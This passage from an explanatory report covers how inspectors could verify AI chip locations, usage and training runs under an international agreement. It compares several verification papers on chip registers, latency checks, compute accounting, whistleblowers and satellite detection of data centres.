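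Listing the chips' serial numbers in the contract would narrow the question, because inspectors could check that those chips were in the building and that H had not also assigned them to another customer. This requires a reliable register of chips from the factory onwards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers such a register feasible because only a handful of companies make advanced chips and their main components. It cites Epoch AI's estimates that 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on public sources, accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, so knowing a chip's owner often does not reveal its location.

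A location check could confirm from a distance where a chip is. A server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it would be at most 100 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, and the secretariat would need servers elsewhere to tell which. Scher and Thiergart think such checks probably need better chip security first. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even a secure check would not identify the customer.

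Of these sources, only usage records, especially the provider's allocation logs, could show directly who had the 5,000 chips in February. H's provider might falsify these records, so the secretariat should compare them with the customer's own logs and with bank payments.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding use of such records, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run:

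unverified chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − verified chip-hours

A site with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. Inspectors would therefore have to verify nearly 97 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. One way to verify an entry is to repeat part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.

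### Where the verification papers disagree

The papers agree that inspectors can count chips today and that checking what the chips compute is much harder, but they differ on how soon that will change. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no date and warns that, until research makes substantial progress, states could probably circumvent both security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but argue that generous access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

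Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites that inspectors already monitor, partly because the operator can switch the chips off if all other checks fail. Switching them off would stop a training run, but it would not settle a dispute about last quarter's rental. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be the main difficulty when a host wants to protect its customers' secrets.

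The papers also disagree about evidence from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers them the most ready option but calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. It also treats national intelligence as a separate source of assurance, whereas Harack and colleagues think that observation without the other state's cooperation is of limited use for learning what chips compute. For a rental dispute, the more cautious view of whistleblowers seems right, because few people at a provider may know which corporate group is behind a shell company, and a government could fairly easily identify whoever had talked.

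None of this evidence helps if the chips are at a site the secretariat does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw some 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one test they cite, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its operator deliberately hid it. The 758 chips that can complete a prohibited training run in 38 days would need less than a tenth of the power of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.
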